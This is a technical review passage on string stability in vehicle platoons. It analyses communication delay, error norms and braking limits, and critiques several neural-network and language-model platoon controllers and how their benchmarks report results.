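With the same gains as before and k_a = 0.5, the required time gap falls from 1.53 s to 0.85 s. The limit set by the lag also falls, from 2τ₀ to 2τ₀/(1 + k_a). Because k_a must stay below 1, data from one vehicle can at best halve the time gap. With position, speed and acceleration from r vehicles ahead, the limit can approach 2τ₀/(1 + r). For a lag of 0.5 s and three vehicles, that is 0.25 s.

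Radio helps much less when vehicles keep a constant distance. According to Darbha and colleagues, such a platoon is always string unstable if each vehicle has data only from a fixed number of vehicles ahead, and adding data from vehicles behind does not fix this. Guaranteeing string stability requires the leader to broadcast to every vehicle, which puts a heavy load on the channel in a long platoon. Catch-up and Slow-down combine a fixed 20 m target with data from vehicles at most two places away. The instability results concern conventional controllers, mostly linear ones, so they do not prove that a neural network must fail under these conditions, but they are a good reason to check whether it does.

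Delay in the radio link cancels part of the benefit. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2024), in *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles*, show that with a delay of ℓ seconds, suitable gains exist for any time gap above

2·(τ₀ + k_a·ℓ) / (1 + k_a)

or above ℓ/2, if that is larger. With τ₀ = 0.5 s and k_a = 0.5 the bound is 0.67 s without delay, 0.73 s with a delay of 0.1 s and 1.0 s with a delay of 0.5 s. The last figure is the limit for a car with no radio at all. Whenever the delay equals the drivetrain lag, the formula gives exactly 2τ₀, and with a longer delay a controller that relies on the message needs a larger gap than one that ignores it.

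Lost messages similarly raise the lower limit on the time gap. Vegamoor, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings*, multiply k_a in the limit by the share of messages that arrive. They simulated a leader and five followers with a lag of 0.5 s, k_a = 0.4 and a channel that lost messages in bursts and delivered only 40% of them. The limit is 0.71 s with a perfect channel, 0.86 s with this one and 1 s without radio. When the leader braked from 25 to 16 m/s, the spacing errors grew along the string at a time gap of 0.75 s and shrank at 0.9 s.

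### Total error and peak error

So far "size" has meant the size of a steady wave. A real disturbance is a single event, and there are two common ways to measure it. The L2 norm squares the deviation, adds it up over time and takes the square root:

‖e‖₂ = √( ∫ e(t)² dt )

Engineers often call its square the energy of the signal. The L∞ norm is simply the largest deviation that occurs at any moment.

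If |G| ≤ 1 at every frequency, the L2 norm of the headway error does not grow from one vehicle to the next. This norm is the error's RMSE multiplied by the square root of the run's length, so L2 string stability means, in effect, that no follower has a higher RMSE than the vehicle ahead of it. Like RMSE, this criterion can miss a brief near-crash. A gap that is 2 m too short for 8 s and a gap that is 4 m too short for 2 s both have an energy (squared L2 norm) of 32 m²·s. If a follower turned the first error into the second, the L2 norm would stay the same while the peak error doubled.

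Two vehicles collide if the gap between them reaches zero even for an instant, so safety depends on the peak of the disturbance. Monteil and colleagues and Vegamoor and colleagues both prefer the L∞ norm for safety because it measures this peak. The peak is harder to control, because it is guaranteed not to grow only if the follower's response to an impulse never changes sign, meaning that the follower never overshoots and swings back. Vegamoor and colleagues point out that engineers have no systematic method for finding controller gains with this property.

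For the simple follower law, Monteil and colleagues require the follower to settle without oscillating. This means (k_v + k_p·h)² ≥ 4·k_p, which gives a time gap of about 1.97 s with the gains used here. The exact gap needed to prevent overshoot is 2 s, where G simplifies to 1/(2s + 1), which is pure smoothing. At 1.53 s the platoon is L2 string stable, but if the car ahead suddenly drops its speed, the follower's speed falls about 2% too far before it recovers. Lengthening the gap to 2 s would remove this overshoot but reduce the capacity of a lane at 120 km/h by about a fifth, according to the capacity formula.

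Vegamoor and colleagues assume that the leader's manoeuvre is limited in strength and ends after a finite time, and that the initial errors are small in total. Under those assumptions, they prove that L2 string stability also keeps every vehicle's peak error below a fixed bound, however long the platoon is. The bound depends on the leader's manoeuvre and on the controller. The theorem does not ensure that the bound is smaller than the gap, so an engineer still has to calculate it and compare the two.

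### Disturbances at every vehicle

Most of this theory lets only the leader misbehave. On a road every vehicle meets its own gust, slope, sensor error or patch of worn asphalt. Besselink and Johansson proposed a definition for this case and called it disturbance string stability. Let xᵢ(t) be vehicle i's deviation from its target state and wᵢ the disturbance acting on it. The platoon has the property if

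maxᵢ |xᵢ(t)| ≤ β(maxᵢ |xᵢ(0)|, t) + σ(maxᵢ ‖wᵢ‖∞)

for every platoon length, where the same functions β and σ must serve for all lengths. The β term covers the errors at the start and shrinks to zero with time. The σ term covers the disturbances, and it is zero when they are zero. In its basic form the definition applies only while the starting errors and disturbances stay below certain limits. It covers nonlinear vehicles as well as linear ones, and it bounds the peak.

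Under this definition, a ratio of exactly 1 is no longer good enough, because errors can add up along the platoon. Suppose each vehicle adds up to 0.2 m of its own error and passes on everything it receives from the vehicle ahead. In the worst case, the 8th follower is off by 1.6 m and the 100th by 20 m. If each vehicle passes on only 90%, the total error can never exceed 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 m, however many vehicles join. Besselink and Johansson prove that, in general, a platoon is disturbance string stable if every vehicle is stable by itself and the share it passes on stays below some fixed number less than 1. An engineer can therefore check one vehicle at a time and add or remove vehicles later.

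Other definitions of string stability differ in what they sum and what they bound. *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (2018) compares several. The weaker L2 version bounds each vehicle's error separately, and suitably tuned controllers with a time gap can meet it. Stronger versions, such as one that bounds the combined error of all vehicles, are much harder to meet. A claim that a platoon "is string stable" therefore means little without a definition. For example, *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees* (Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar, 2026) uses an L2 form of disturbance string stability for a controller with a learned part.

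Steering errors can also travel down a platoon. A platoon has lateral string stability if path-following errors shrink from vehicle to vehicle. In *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons*, Li, Darbha and Zhou (2026) show that followers using only their own sensors cannot guarantee this, but followers that also receive radio data can. *Robust Lateral String Stability and Error Attenuation for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons* (2026) defines the property for disturbances at every vehicle.

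### The crash at the 25th follower

A headway deviation that grows by 10% at each vehicle compounds down the platoon, so growth that looks harmless in a short platoon can become large in a long one. If the deviation is 2 m at the front, it is 2 × 1.1ⁿ metres at follower n.

| Follower | Deviation |
|---|---|
| 1st | 2.2 m |
| 7th | 3.9 m |
| 8th | 4.3 m |
| 16th | 9.2 m |
| 24th | 19.7 m |
| 25th | 21.7 m |

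With a 20 m gap between vehicles, the 25th follower hits the vehicle ahead. An eight-vehicle test has only seven followers, and the last one's gap shrinks by 3.9 m, leaving 16 m.

The problem would not show up in the usual scores either. If the deviations are sinusoidal, the pooled RMSE-H over the seven followers is 2.15 m. It is 2.12 m for a platoon in which every follower's deviation peaks at 3 m, with no growth from one vehicle to the next. The two controllers score almost the same, but the second could run a platoon of a hundred vehicles without a crash.

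Real growth is less regular than this. With the gains used above, a follower law that keeps a constant distance would amplify a 2 m disturbance to 20 m by the 7th follower, and one that keeps a time gap of 1 s would do so by the 40th, but only if the leader kept oscillating at the frequency that is amplified most. A single tap on the brakes produces a mixture of fast and slow waves. The fast ones die out over the first few vehicles while the slow ones are still small, so the disturbance can shrink before it grows.

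In simulations by Monteil and colleagues, a leader braked at 1 m/s² for 5 s in front of identical cars driven by a string-unstable Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The peak speed deviation shrank over the first vehicles and then grew further back, so a test of only those first vehicles would have missed the growth. A short platoon can show that a controller amplifies disturbances, but showing that it does not requires analyzing the controller or testing a much longer platoon.

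### Measuring amplification from recorded speeds

The amplification ratio is the size of a disturbance at one vehicle divided by its size at the vehicle ahead. A researcher can measure it from a log file without knowing the controller's formula. For example, if a platoon is driving at 25 m/s and the leader slows down and recovers, the ratio for each following vehicle is its largest drop in speed divided by that of the vehicle ahead.

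| Vehicle | Largest speed drop | Ratio to the vehicle ahead | Ratio to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4.0 m/s | | |
| 1st follower | 4.4 m/s | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2nd follower | 3.3 m/s | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3rd follower (tail) | 3.8 m/s | 1.15 | 0.95 |

The disturbance shrinks by 5% from head to tail, although two of the three followers amplify it. Monteil and colleagues call a string strictly stable if no link amplifies the disturbance, and weakly stable if the disturbance is no larger at the end of a stretch than at its start. Weak stability is useful in mixed traffic, where an automated car can damp a disturbance that a human driver ahead has amplified. In one of their examples, the first follower's amplification ratio peaks at 1.06, but the next follower damps the same frequencies enough that the pair's combined ratio never exceeds 1. In a platoon of identical controllers, a good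 head-to-tail figure is a warning if individual links amplify the disturbance, because reordering the vehicles or adding a few more could turn the overall damping into amplification.

If every link has an amplification ratio of 1.03 and the researcher tolerates 5% growth per link, each link passes, but the disturbance grows by 23% over seven followers. It is safer to calculate the ratio for the whole platoon as well as for each link.

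*SSP-DMGTimeNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that uses the whole speed record instead of one peak. The method subtracts a moving average from each vehicle's speed to remove slow trends, leaving the fluctuations. For every pair of vehicles in the platoon, it then divides the L2 norm of the rear vehicle's fluctuations by that of the vehicle further ahead. It also uses a Fourier transform to split each speed record into waves of different frequencies, and takes the same ratio at each frequency to see which waves grow. A platoon counts as string stable only if no pair's ratio exceeds 1 plus a small tolerance on either test.

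A neural network that predicts how a platoon will move can have a low average error and still exaggerate disturbances along the string. One study added the amplification ratios to the network's training objective, after which only 0.65% of its predictions for five-car platoons exceeded the limit. But each prediction covers only 3 s, less than one cycle of the waves that the follower law above amplifies, which take 10 to 16 s or more. The result shows that the network rarely exaggerates quick fluctuations, but the study did not test whether it exaggerates slow growth.

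Measured amplification ratios can also mislead. If the leader's disturbance is very small, the ratio's denominator is close to zero, and sensor noise looks like amplification. A hill or gust that disturbs a follower also affects the ratio. An L2 ratio below 1 does not rule out a growing peak, so a safety test should also include the smallest gap and the ratio of the largest deviations. These checks matter outside simulation too, since road tests have found amplification in ACC systems already on sale.

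### When the brakes reach their limit

A string stability guarantee holds only while every vehicle can carry out its controller's commands, as Vegamoor and colleagues note. In emergency braking, the commands exceed what the vehicles can do, so simple arithmetic is more informative than G.

Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s with a time headway of 0.6 s, which is a gap of 15 m. The one ahead brakes at 7 m/s² until it stops. The follower starts braking 0.3 s later, after travelling 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 m. It can brake at only 6 m/s², so it needs 25²/(2 × 6) = 52.08 m to stop, which is 7.44 m more than the 25²/(2 × 7) = 44.64 m needed by the vehicle ahead. The delay and the weaker braking together use 14.94 m of the gap, so the vehicles stop about 6 cm apart. If the follower could brake at only 5.9 m/s², it would hit the vehicle ahead at about 3 m/s.

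*Longitudinal Control of Vehicles in Traffic Microsimulation* (2020) gives the general formula. With D as the total delay and b as the braking rate, the smallest safe gap is

v·D + v²/(2b) − v_ahead²/(2b_ahead)

The formula also shows the effect of a difference in speed. *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* (2016) uses the example of a lead vehicle at 15 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² and a follower at 18 m/s that can brake at 7 m/s². The follower needs 11.9 m more to stop, and a delay of 0.3 s adds another 5.4 m.

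The formula compares only the final positions, which is a mistake when the follower has better brakes. If the two vehicles in the first example are swapped, so that the one ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower at 7, the formula gives a required gap of only 6 cm. But the follower starts braking 0.3 s late, when it is already closing at 1.8 m/s. It needs another 1.8 s to match the speed of the vehicle ahead, and by then the gap has shrunk by 1.9 m. The calculation in *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* therefore also checks the moments before both vehicles have stopped.

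If every follower reacts 0.3 s after the vehicle directly ahead, every gap shrinks by the same 7.5 m, so the effect of the delay does not accumulate along the platoon. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) builds on similar reasoning. If a pair of vehicles stays far enough apart when the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can to a standstill, the pair can stay safe however the front vehicle brakes. Under certain conditions, this result extends from pair to pair down the whole platoon.

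Unequal brakes are harder to deal with. Braking strength varies with tyres, wear, load and road surface, and *Assessing the safety benefits of CACC+ based coordination* (2024) warns that collisions can get worse if every vehicle simply brakes as hard as it can. One remedy is for the leader to brake no harder than the weakest-braking vehicle behind it can. In the 15 m example this would save the follower 7.4 m, but the leader would need 7.4 m more road to stop and could hit an obstacle ahead.

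Vegamoor and colleagues tested how much string stability helps in such an emergency. They simulated a leader and five followers at 30 m/s with a time gap of 1 s, which is enough for string stability with or without radio if all the vehicles are alike. They drew each vehicle's maximum braking rate at random from a published distribution for passenger cars, then had the leader brake to a stop as hard as it could. They ran 10,000 simulations with ACC and 10,000 with CACC, and collisions occurred with both. Collisions were rarer and involved fewer vehicles with CACC, but the simulated radio link was perfect.

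## Neural-network controllers trained in simulation

Much of the later work on trained platoon controllers draws on two simulated tests that Chu and colleagues built in 2020. Some researchers reuse the tests, and others reuse the reward or the way the network controls the car. The scores are out of date because training methods have changed, but the benchmark is still worth examining because Chu and colleagues published how often each controller crashed.

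### The 2020 benchmark

Eight vehicles drive for 60 s, and each chooses an action every 0.1 s. The first vehicle follows a virtual car that drives at the target speed, so all eight have a headway to keep. In Catch-up, the first gap starts at 60 to 80 m, larger than the others, and the target speed stays at 15 m/s. In Slow-down, every gap starts at 20 m, and the target speed falls over the first 30 s.

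At each step a vehicle pays a cost of

(h − 20)² + (v − v\*)² + 0.1·u²

where h is its headway, v its speed, v\* the current target speed and u its acceleration. The reward is the negative of this cost. A collision costs every vehicle a further 1,000.

The crash penalty of 1,000 is a weak deterrent on its own. At the start of a Catch-up run, the first vehicle is 40 to 60 m too far back, which adds 1,600 to 3,600 to its cost at each step. *Communication-Efficient MARL for Platoon Stability and Energy-efficiency Co-optimization* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reuses these cost terms and the penalty, ends the training episode after a crash, and discounts future costs by 1% per step. With that discount, a constant headway error of 3.2 m, which costs about 10 per step, adds up to 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000, the same as a crash. The extra training penalty for headways under 10 m still gives the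 network a reason to avoid crashing.

The four settings that the network can choose combine gains of 0 or 0.5 for α and β in the optimal velocity model,

u = α·(V(h) − v) + β·(v_ahead − v)

where V(h) is the preferred speed at headway h. Its maximum is 30 m/s, and it is exactly 15 m/s at 20 m. The formula therefore already settles at the benchmark's final target, and the network only has to learn when to switch its two terms on and off.

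Chu and colleagues compared six training methods. According to the description of *deeprl dist*, their public code, all six build on the same algorithm, advantage actor-critic. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes it more likely. In IA2C, FPrint and ConseNet, the vehicles use information from their neighbours but do not learn what to send. In DIAL, CommNet and Chu and colleagues' own NeurComm, they also learn what to send.

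Chu and colleagues also added a spatial discount factor, which gives less weight to the rewards of more distant vehicles. With a factor of 0.9, for example, the reward of a vehicle seven places away is weighted at 48% of its full value. This steadies training, because the changing behaviour of distant vehicles has less effect on what each vehicle learns.

### Crashes in Slow-down

Each of the six trained controllers drove 50 test episodes in each scenario. None crashed in Catch-up. In Slow-down, they crashed in 8, 12, 13, 16, 23 and 50 episodes. With so few episodes, the difference between 8 and 12 crashes could easily be chance, but the difference between 8 and 23 is too large for that.

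The gain-picking design suggests how such crashes can happen. At the start of a mild Slow-down run, a vehicle drives at 22.5 m/s with a 20 m gap, for which the formula's target speed is 15 m/s. If the vehicle sets α to 0.5, the first term alone gives a braking command of 3.75 m/s², which the simulator limits to 2.5 m/s². If the vehicle behind has set both gains to zero, it does not brake, and the gap between them shrinks by 19 m, enough for a collision, in 3.9 s. Neither choice is wrong by itself, so the policies have to learn to coordinate them.

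Chu and colleagues appear to count each crashed run as zero in their averages. Dividing a method's average Slow-down headway by its share of crash-free runs gives about 21 m for every method that completed any run. If that reading is right, a controller that crashed in 23 of 50 runs would have a published average headway of about 11 m. A reader could mistake that for close following when it mostly reflects the number of crashes.

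The description of the code does not explain why ConseNet had a headway SD of 0 in Catch-up but the worst reward. The platoon may have hardly reacted. If all the vehicles start at the target speed and always choose zero gains, the large gap in front never closes, no vehicle crashes, and every headway stays constant for 60 s. In Slow-down, the same behaviour would make the first vehicle hit the virtual car within 12 s, because the virtual car slows at 0.25 m/s² or more. The published scores do not show whether any controller behaved this way.

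Hua and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. They tested five methods with eight vehicles, and the two methods with the lowest standard deviations in spacing received the two worst rewards.

| Method | Reward | Average spacing | Spacing SD | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDC-MARL (their own) | −315 | 20.76 m | 0.78 m | 0.15 m/s² |
| IA2C | −351 | 20.75 m | 0.81 m | 0.11 m/s² |
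| FPrint | −409 | 21.68 m | 0.31 m | 0.08 m/s² |
| CommNet | −559 | 22.38 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m/s² |
| DIAL | −636 | 22.08 m | 0.20 m | 0.04 m/s² |

CommNet's vehicles barely accelerated, but Hua and colleagues note that its first vehicle diverged from the others. The average headway was 22.38 m, so if the other seven vehicles had held 20 m, the first would have been at about 39 m. A platoon can therefore be steady because its controller leaves the largest error uncorrected.

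### Why the tail keeps oscillating

Chu and colleagues also plotted the headway and speed of the first and last vehicles. The first vehicle settled at the target headway and speed, while the last was still oscillating. They suggest that the oscillation comes from the hand-written formula under the network and the delay in passing information between vehicles.

The string-stability test for the simple follower law supports the first suggestion. Near the target, the optimal velocity model behaves like that law with a time gap of 1/V′, where V′ is the slope of V(h). At 20 m, V′ is 1.57 per second, so the time gap is only 0.64 s. The condition for disturbances not to grow becomes

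α + 2β ≥ 2·V′ = 3.14

whenever α is above zero. The largest value the network can choose is 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. The table shows what each setting does if a vehicle holds it constant.

| α | β | Corrects the gap? | Largest amplification per vehicle | From the first vehicle to the eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 1.14 | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | Yes | 1.85 | 73 times |
| 0 | 0.5 | No | 1.00 | No growth |
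| 0 | 0 | No | No reaction | No reaction |

Both settings that correct the gap amplify slow waves, and the setting that only matches speed leaves gap errors in place. Switching between the settings many times a second averages them, but this helps little. An average of α = 0.1 and β = 0.5 still amplifies the worst wave by a factor of 1.13 per vehicle. A trained policy can do better than a fixed average by timing its switches to traffic conditions, so this does not prove that the tail must oscillate. But none of the four settings available to the network solves the problem alone, and the limit of 0.5 on the gains appears to be too low.

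The delay also contributes. If a message travels two vehicles back per control step, it takes four steps, or 0.4 s, to get from the first vehicle to the eighth. A larger β would reduce the amplification but make the platoon more sensitive to such delays.

### Better training: DPPO and DMPO

Many later researchers switched to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. For each action the vehicle took, PPO divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Moving this ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, brings no further improvement in the training objective. For example, if an action had a probability of 0.30 and turned out well, raising it above 0.36 in one update has no added benefit. The limit helps in a platoon because all the vehicles learn at once.

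*Partially Connected Automated Vehicle Cooperative Control Strategy with a Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies a version of PPO called distributed PPO, or DPPO, to strings in which only some vehicles have radio. The researchers chose reinforcement learning over constrained optimization, which would have used hard limits instead of soft penalties in the reward, because solving the constrained problem in real time while maintaining string stability was too difficult. Training does the heavy computation offline, and the resulting network runs quickly in the car. However, soft penalties discourage violations without ruling them out. DPPO can also stand for decentralized PPO, in which each vehicle trains on local information, so a comparison that uses the abbreviation may refer to either method.

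*Scalable Model-based Policy Optimization for Decentralized Networked Systems* (2022) presents DMPO, a model-based method. The vehicles learn to predict what will happen next and train their policies partly on those predictions, so they need less simulated driving. Each vehicle's critic works without a view of the whole platoon. The researchers prove that the resulting policy updates closely approximate the true ones, and report performance comparable to some of the best multi-agent methods of the time with less data.

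In DMPO's Catch-up run, vehicles 1, 5 and 8 settle at 20 m and 15 m/s. This improves on the 2020 results, in which the tail of the platoon oscillated, although Catch-up is the test in which none of the original six controllers crashed. Chen and colleagues later used both DPPO and DMPO as baselines for their language-model agents.

### Letting the network brake fully

Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, criticise earlier trained controllers for limiting acceleration to a range that excluded emergency braking. Their own network sets the acceleration directly, from 9 m/s² of braking to 2 m/s² of acceleration. It uses no radio and has only two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Its four inputs are the car's own speed and acceleration, the gap to the car ahead and that car's relative speed.

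The reward differs from Chu and colleagues' in ways that matter for safety. The target gap is 2 m plus 1.5 s of travel, or 24.5 m at 15 m/s, in place of a fixed distance. A separate term responds to closing speed. It calculates

b = (closing speed)² / gap

and penalises the car if b exceeds a comfortable 2 m/s². This b is twice the braking that the car actually needs if the one ahead holds its speed, so the penalty starts early. In the 2020 cost, closing at 6 m/s and falling back at 6 m/s from the target speed both cost 36. Hart and colleagues also keep the safety penalty between −1 and 0, because they found that a bounded value made learning more stable.

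The network was trained behind randomly generated leaders whose speed changes resemble those of real drivers, so no two training runs were the same. In tests behind artificial and recorded leaders, a string of five followers was string stable and free of crashes, even in extreme situations. This result was obtained under easy conditions, because the simulated cars carry out each command exactly, with no drivetrain lag, and the 1.5 s time gap leaves much more room than the 0.64 s implied by the 2020 formula at its target.

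### Errors gap by gap

Abdelrahman and colleagues trained a network on three vehicles together and then used it to control eight. They simulated the cars in the game engine Unity, which models car physics in more detail than the 2020 benchmark does. The network sets steering and throttle from 16 distance sensors, the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and data from that car. Training took 25 million steps. The cars drive at up to 40 km/h with a target gap of 10 m.

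The researchers describe the reward as "sharing and caring". A vehicle earns 50 points when the one behind it reaches the finish, which gives it a reason to avoid manoeuvres its follower cannot handle. They also raised the crash penalty from 10 to 50 during training because cars that faced heavy penalties from the start sometimes learned to stop driving.

The errors are reported separately for each gap, so a reader can see where along the platoon they arise. The table shows two of the tests. In the first, the leader slowed suddenly on a straight road. In the second, the platoon drove a track with tight turns and obstacles. Negative errors mean the gap was too short.

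| Gap | Leader slows: RMSE | Largest error | Error it settled at | Track with obstacles: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 m | +3.2 m | −0.8 m | 2.49 m |
| 2 | 2.27 m | −5.6 m | −3.4 m | 0.71 m |
| 3 | 2.16 m | −6.0 m | −1.9 m | 1.94 m |
| 4 | 1.73 m | −4.7 m | −3.9 m | 2.34 m |
| 5 | 0.91 m | −2.7 m | −2.7 m | 0.53 m |
| 6 | 0.49 m | −0.9 m | −0.6 m | 1.27 m |
| 7 | 0.13 m | −0.3 m | −0.3 m | 2.03 m |

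In the first test, the error grew by 20% from the first gap to the second. It then shrank along the platoon, as it should in a string-stable platoon, until the last gap hardly moved. But every gap settled short of its target, and together they ended up 13.6 m shorter than the intended 70 m, which left less room for the next disturbance. Abdelrahman and colleagues attribute the shortfall to their flexible spacing policy and to the reward for reaching the finish quickly.

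This pattern disappears on the track with obstacles, where the error grows at several links and the seventh gap has an RMSE of 2.03 m, 16 times its value in the first test. Turns and obstacles disturb every vehicle, whereas a braking leader disturbs only the front of the platoon. The pooled RMSEs, 1.58 m in the first test and 1.77 m in the second, would not show that the error shrank towards the tail only in the first. Abdelrahman and colleagues conclude that the platoon is string stable in both tests, but the RMSEs from the second do not support that.

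### Fewer bits between vehicles

Hua and colleagues reused the 2020 formula and its choice of gains, and added the power used by the electric motor to the cost. Their method, BDC-MARL, reduces the data that vehicles exchange while they learn. Each vehicle has its own network and adjusts its weights towards those of its neighbours, but it receives only the sign of each neighbour's weight (−1, 0 or 1). If a vehicle's own weight is negative and the neighbour's is positive, the vehicle raises its weight by a small fixed amount, but if both are positive, it leaves its weight unchanged, however different the two values are. Hua and colleagues expect the training to happen offline, so the method does little to relieve a busy radio channel on the road.

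BDC-MARL's reported power saving of up to 5.8% is relative to CommNet, which used the most power of the five methods (18.94 kW, against 17.85 kW for BDC-MARL). Relative to IA2C, which used 17.97 kW, the saving is 0.7%.

None of the five methods crashed in 50 test runs. Four of them share their names with methods from the 2020 comparison, but the lack of crashes probably doesn't show an improvement over the Slow-down results. The average speeds were 15.0 to 15.3 m/s, while a platoon that follows the target in even the mildest Slow-down run averages 16.9 m/s. Hua and colleagues probably tested something closer to Catch-up, where the 2020 controllers did not crash either.

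They also compared four simulated cars with recordings of commercial cars using ACC, at target spacings of 12, 16 and 20 m and a target speed of 11 m/s. The spacing of the simulated cars varied less, with an SD of 1.37 to 2.27 m against 3.68 to 5.36 m. The comparison favours the simulated cars, because the recorded leaders braked quickly and then accelerated again. Commercial ACC normally keeps a time gap, so its spacing should change with speed, and some of the variation in the real cars is correct behaviour.

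### A network with a memory

A network that receives only the current speeds and gaps cannot tell whether the leader has just begun to brake or is about to stop braking. *LSTM-Based Centralized/Decentralized Controller Design for Vehicular Platooning* (Nakai, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward from step to step. Six automated followers drive behind a human-driven leader. One network controls all six in the centralized version, while in the decentralized version each vehicle has its own network and receives data from three vehicles ahead.

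Because the simulated cars obey known equations, the training program can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the whole run, so it adjusts the weights directly instead of by trial and error. It minimises the squared spacing error e of every vehicle, plus a penalty whenever a vehicle's squared error exceeds that of the vehicle ahead. This penalty trains the controller for a form of string stability. It starts at the second follower, so it does not cover the step from the leader to the first follower, where the largest error occurred.

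With the LSTM, the average squared error fell from each vehicle to the next. With a network without memory, it did not always fall. The centralized version had a lower average squared error than the decentralized one (8.35 m² against 10.26 m²) but took 748 minutes to train, compared with 350. Decentralized training proceeds from front to back and starts each vehicle from the weights of the one ahead.

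These errors are harder to interpret than they look, because the target itself moves. With the published parameters, the desired gap in metres is

3 + v·(0.1 − 0.2·(v_ahead − v))

When both cars travel at 25 m/s, the target distance is 5.5 m, a time headway of 0.22 s. The target rises to 10.5 m if the car ahead is 1 m/s slower and drops to 0.5 m if it is 1 m/s faster. An error of a few metres can therefore come from a change in the target rather than from the car's motion.

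The size of the errors is also a concern. A mean squared error of 8.35 m² corresponds to an RMSE of 2.9 m, more than half of the 5.5 m gap. Nakai and colleagues describe the errors behind the first follower as close to zero. If the first follower accounted for all the error, its RMSE would be 7.1 m. Errors that large must come mostly from gaps that are too long, or the cars would have collided, but the researchers do not report the number of collisions or the smallest gap.

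The disturbances were also gentle. The leader's acceleration stayed within ±0.1 m/s², one twenty-fifth of the limit in the 2020 benchmark. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on synthetic data and leave real driving records, slopes and mixed traffic to future work.

### Learning who should join

In *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles*, the network decides whether a connected vehicle joins the platoon ahead or drives independently, while fixed car-following formulas control acceleration. Cars without radio can be in a platoon if an automated car next to them measures their motion and transmits it. This makes longer platoons possible, and the network has to balance road capacity against stability.

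The stability measure is a weighted average, over six kinds of car-following, of the same test that decides whether a single follower law amplifies disturbances. A positive value means that small disturbances die out. In training with 1,000 vehicles, the policy raised the value from −2.15 to −1.55, which the researchers call a 27.9% improvement. The value is still negative, so by this criterion disturbances still grow, but more slowly. The policy raised the value mainly by keeping platoons shorter. They averaged 5.84 vehicles, with a maximum of about 24, compared with about 34 under the fixed joining rules. Lane capacity fell by 4.6%, to 2,115 vehicles per hour.

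The researchers then tested strings of 100 vehicles at 20 m/s, in which the first vehicle braked at 1 m/s² for 3 s and then recovered. When only one vehicle in ten was both automated and connected, the peak of the average inverse time to collision was 53% lower than with conventional platoons. However, the test was mild, and the conventional scheme was already safe. Its worst inverse time to collision was 0.0562 per second, or a time to collision of nearly 18 s, far above the critical 4 s that Jiang and colleagues used. The simulation also assumes perfect communication and lets platoons form and dissolve instantly.

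The studies differ so much in what they controlled, measured and counted that their scores cannot be ranked.

| Study | Vehicles in the tests | What the network decides | Main measures | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 8 | Gains of a formula | Reward; average and SD of headway and speed | Counted: none in Catch-up, 8 to 50 of 50 runs in Slow-down |
| Hart and colleagues | Leader and 5 followers | Acceleration | Reward, string stability, comfort | None reported |
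| Abdelrahman and colleagues | 8 | Steering and throttle | RMSE, SD, largest and settled error of each gap | Counted: none with radio, one without |
| Hua and colleagues | 8, and 4 for recorded traffic | Gains of a formula | Average and SD of spacing, speed, acceleration and power | Counted: none in 50 runs |
| Nakai and colleagues | Leader and 6 followers | Force on the car | Squared spacing error, by vehicle and on average | No count |
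| *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* | 100 | Whether to join a platoon | Stability test, inverse time to collision, spread of speeds | No count |

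## Language-model agents as platoon controllers

A learned policy suits only the task it was trained on. Chen and colleagues trained DPPO and DMPO, two of their comparison policies, for about 39 and 75 hours on one graphics card, and would need to retrain them for a platoon of a different length. Their own system, MACRO-LLM, needs no such training. Each vehicle has its own agent, a general-purpose language model such as GPT-4o with prompts and supporting code.

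The tests used the researchers' own versions of the Catch-up and Slow-down scenarios, with eight vehicles and a decision every 0.5 s. Each agent observes its own vehicle and the vehicles directly ahead and behind.

### One decision, step by step

At the start of each step, the agent writes a short plan for reaching the target and notes how its neighbours may affect it. It then proposes an acceleration for its own vehicle and recommends one for each neighbour.

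In an invented example, vehicle 4 drives at 15.4 m/s, 18 m behind vehicle 3, which holds 15 m/s. The agent proposes braking at 0.5 m/s² and predicts the result two steps ahead. After 0.5 s the speed is 15.15 m/s and the gap 17.86 m, and after 1 s they are 14.9 m/s and 17.85 m. If a predicted state breaks a constraint, the agent picks a more cautious acceleration and tries again, up to ten times within one call to the model. The first step has to satisfy every constraint, but the second only has to pass a looser check.

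A 1 s lookahead is short for a safety check. Suppose a follower is 15 m behind a vehicle at constant speed and closing at 10 m/s. At full braking of 2.5 m/s², it needs 20 m to match speeds, so a collision is unavoidable. But the gap after 1 s is still 6.25 m, so the proposal would pass if the constraint were the one-metre minimum from the 2020 benchmark.

Next, the agents exchange proposals. Two neighbours agree if their proposals differ by less than 0.1 m/s². If vehicle 5 recommends that vehicle 4 brake at only 0.2 m/s², they disagree, and the agent for vehicle 4 assigns weights to its own proposal, to its neighbour's and to the trend among vehicles it cannot see. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a trend of −0.3 m/s², the new proposal is

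0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.39 m/s²

The agent checks this value with another two-step prediction. Negotiation ends when the neighbours agree or after three rounds.

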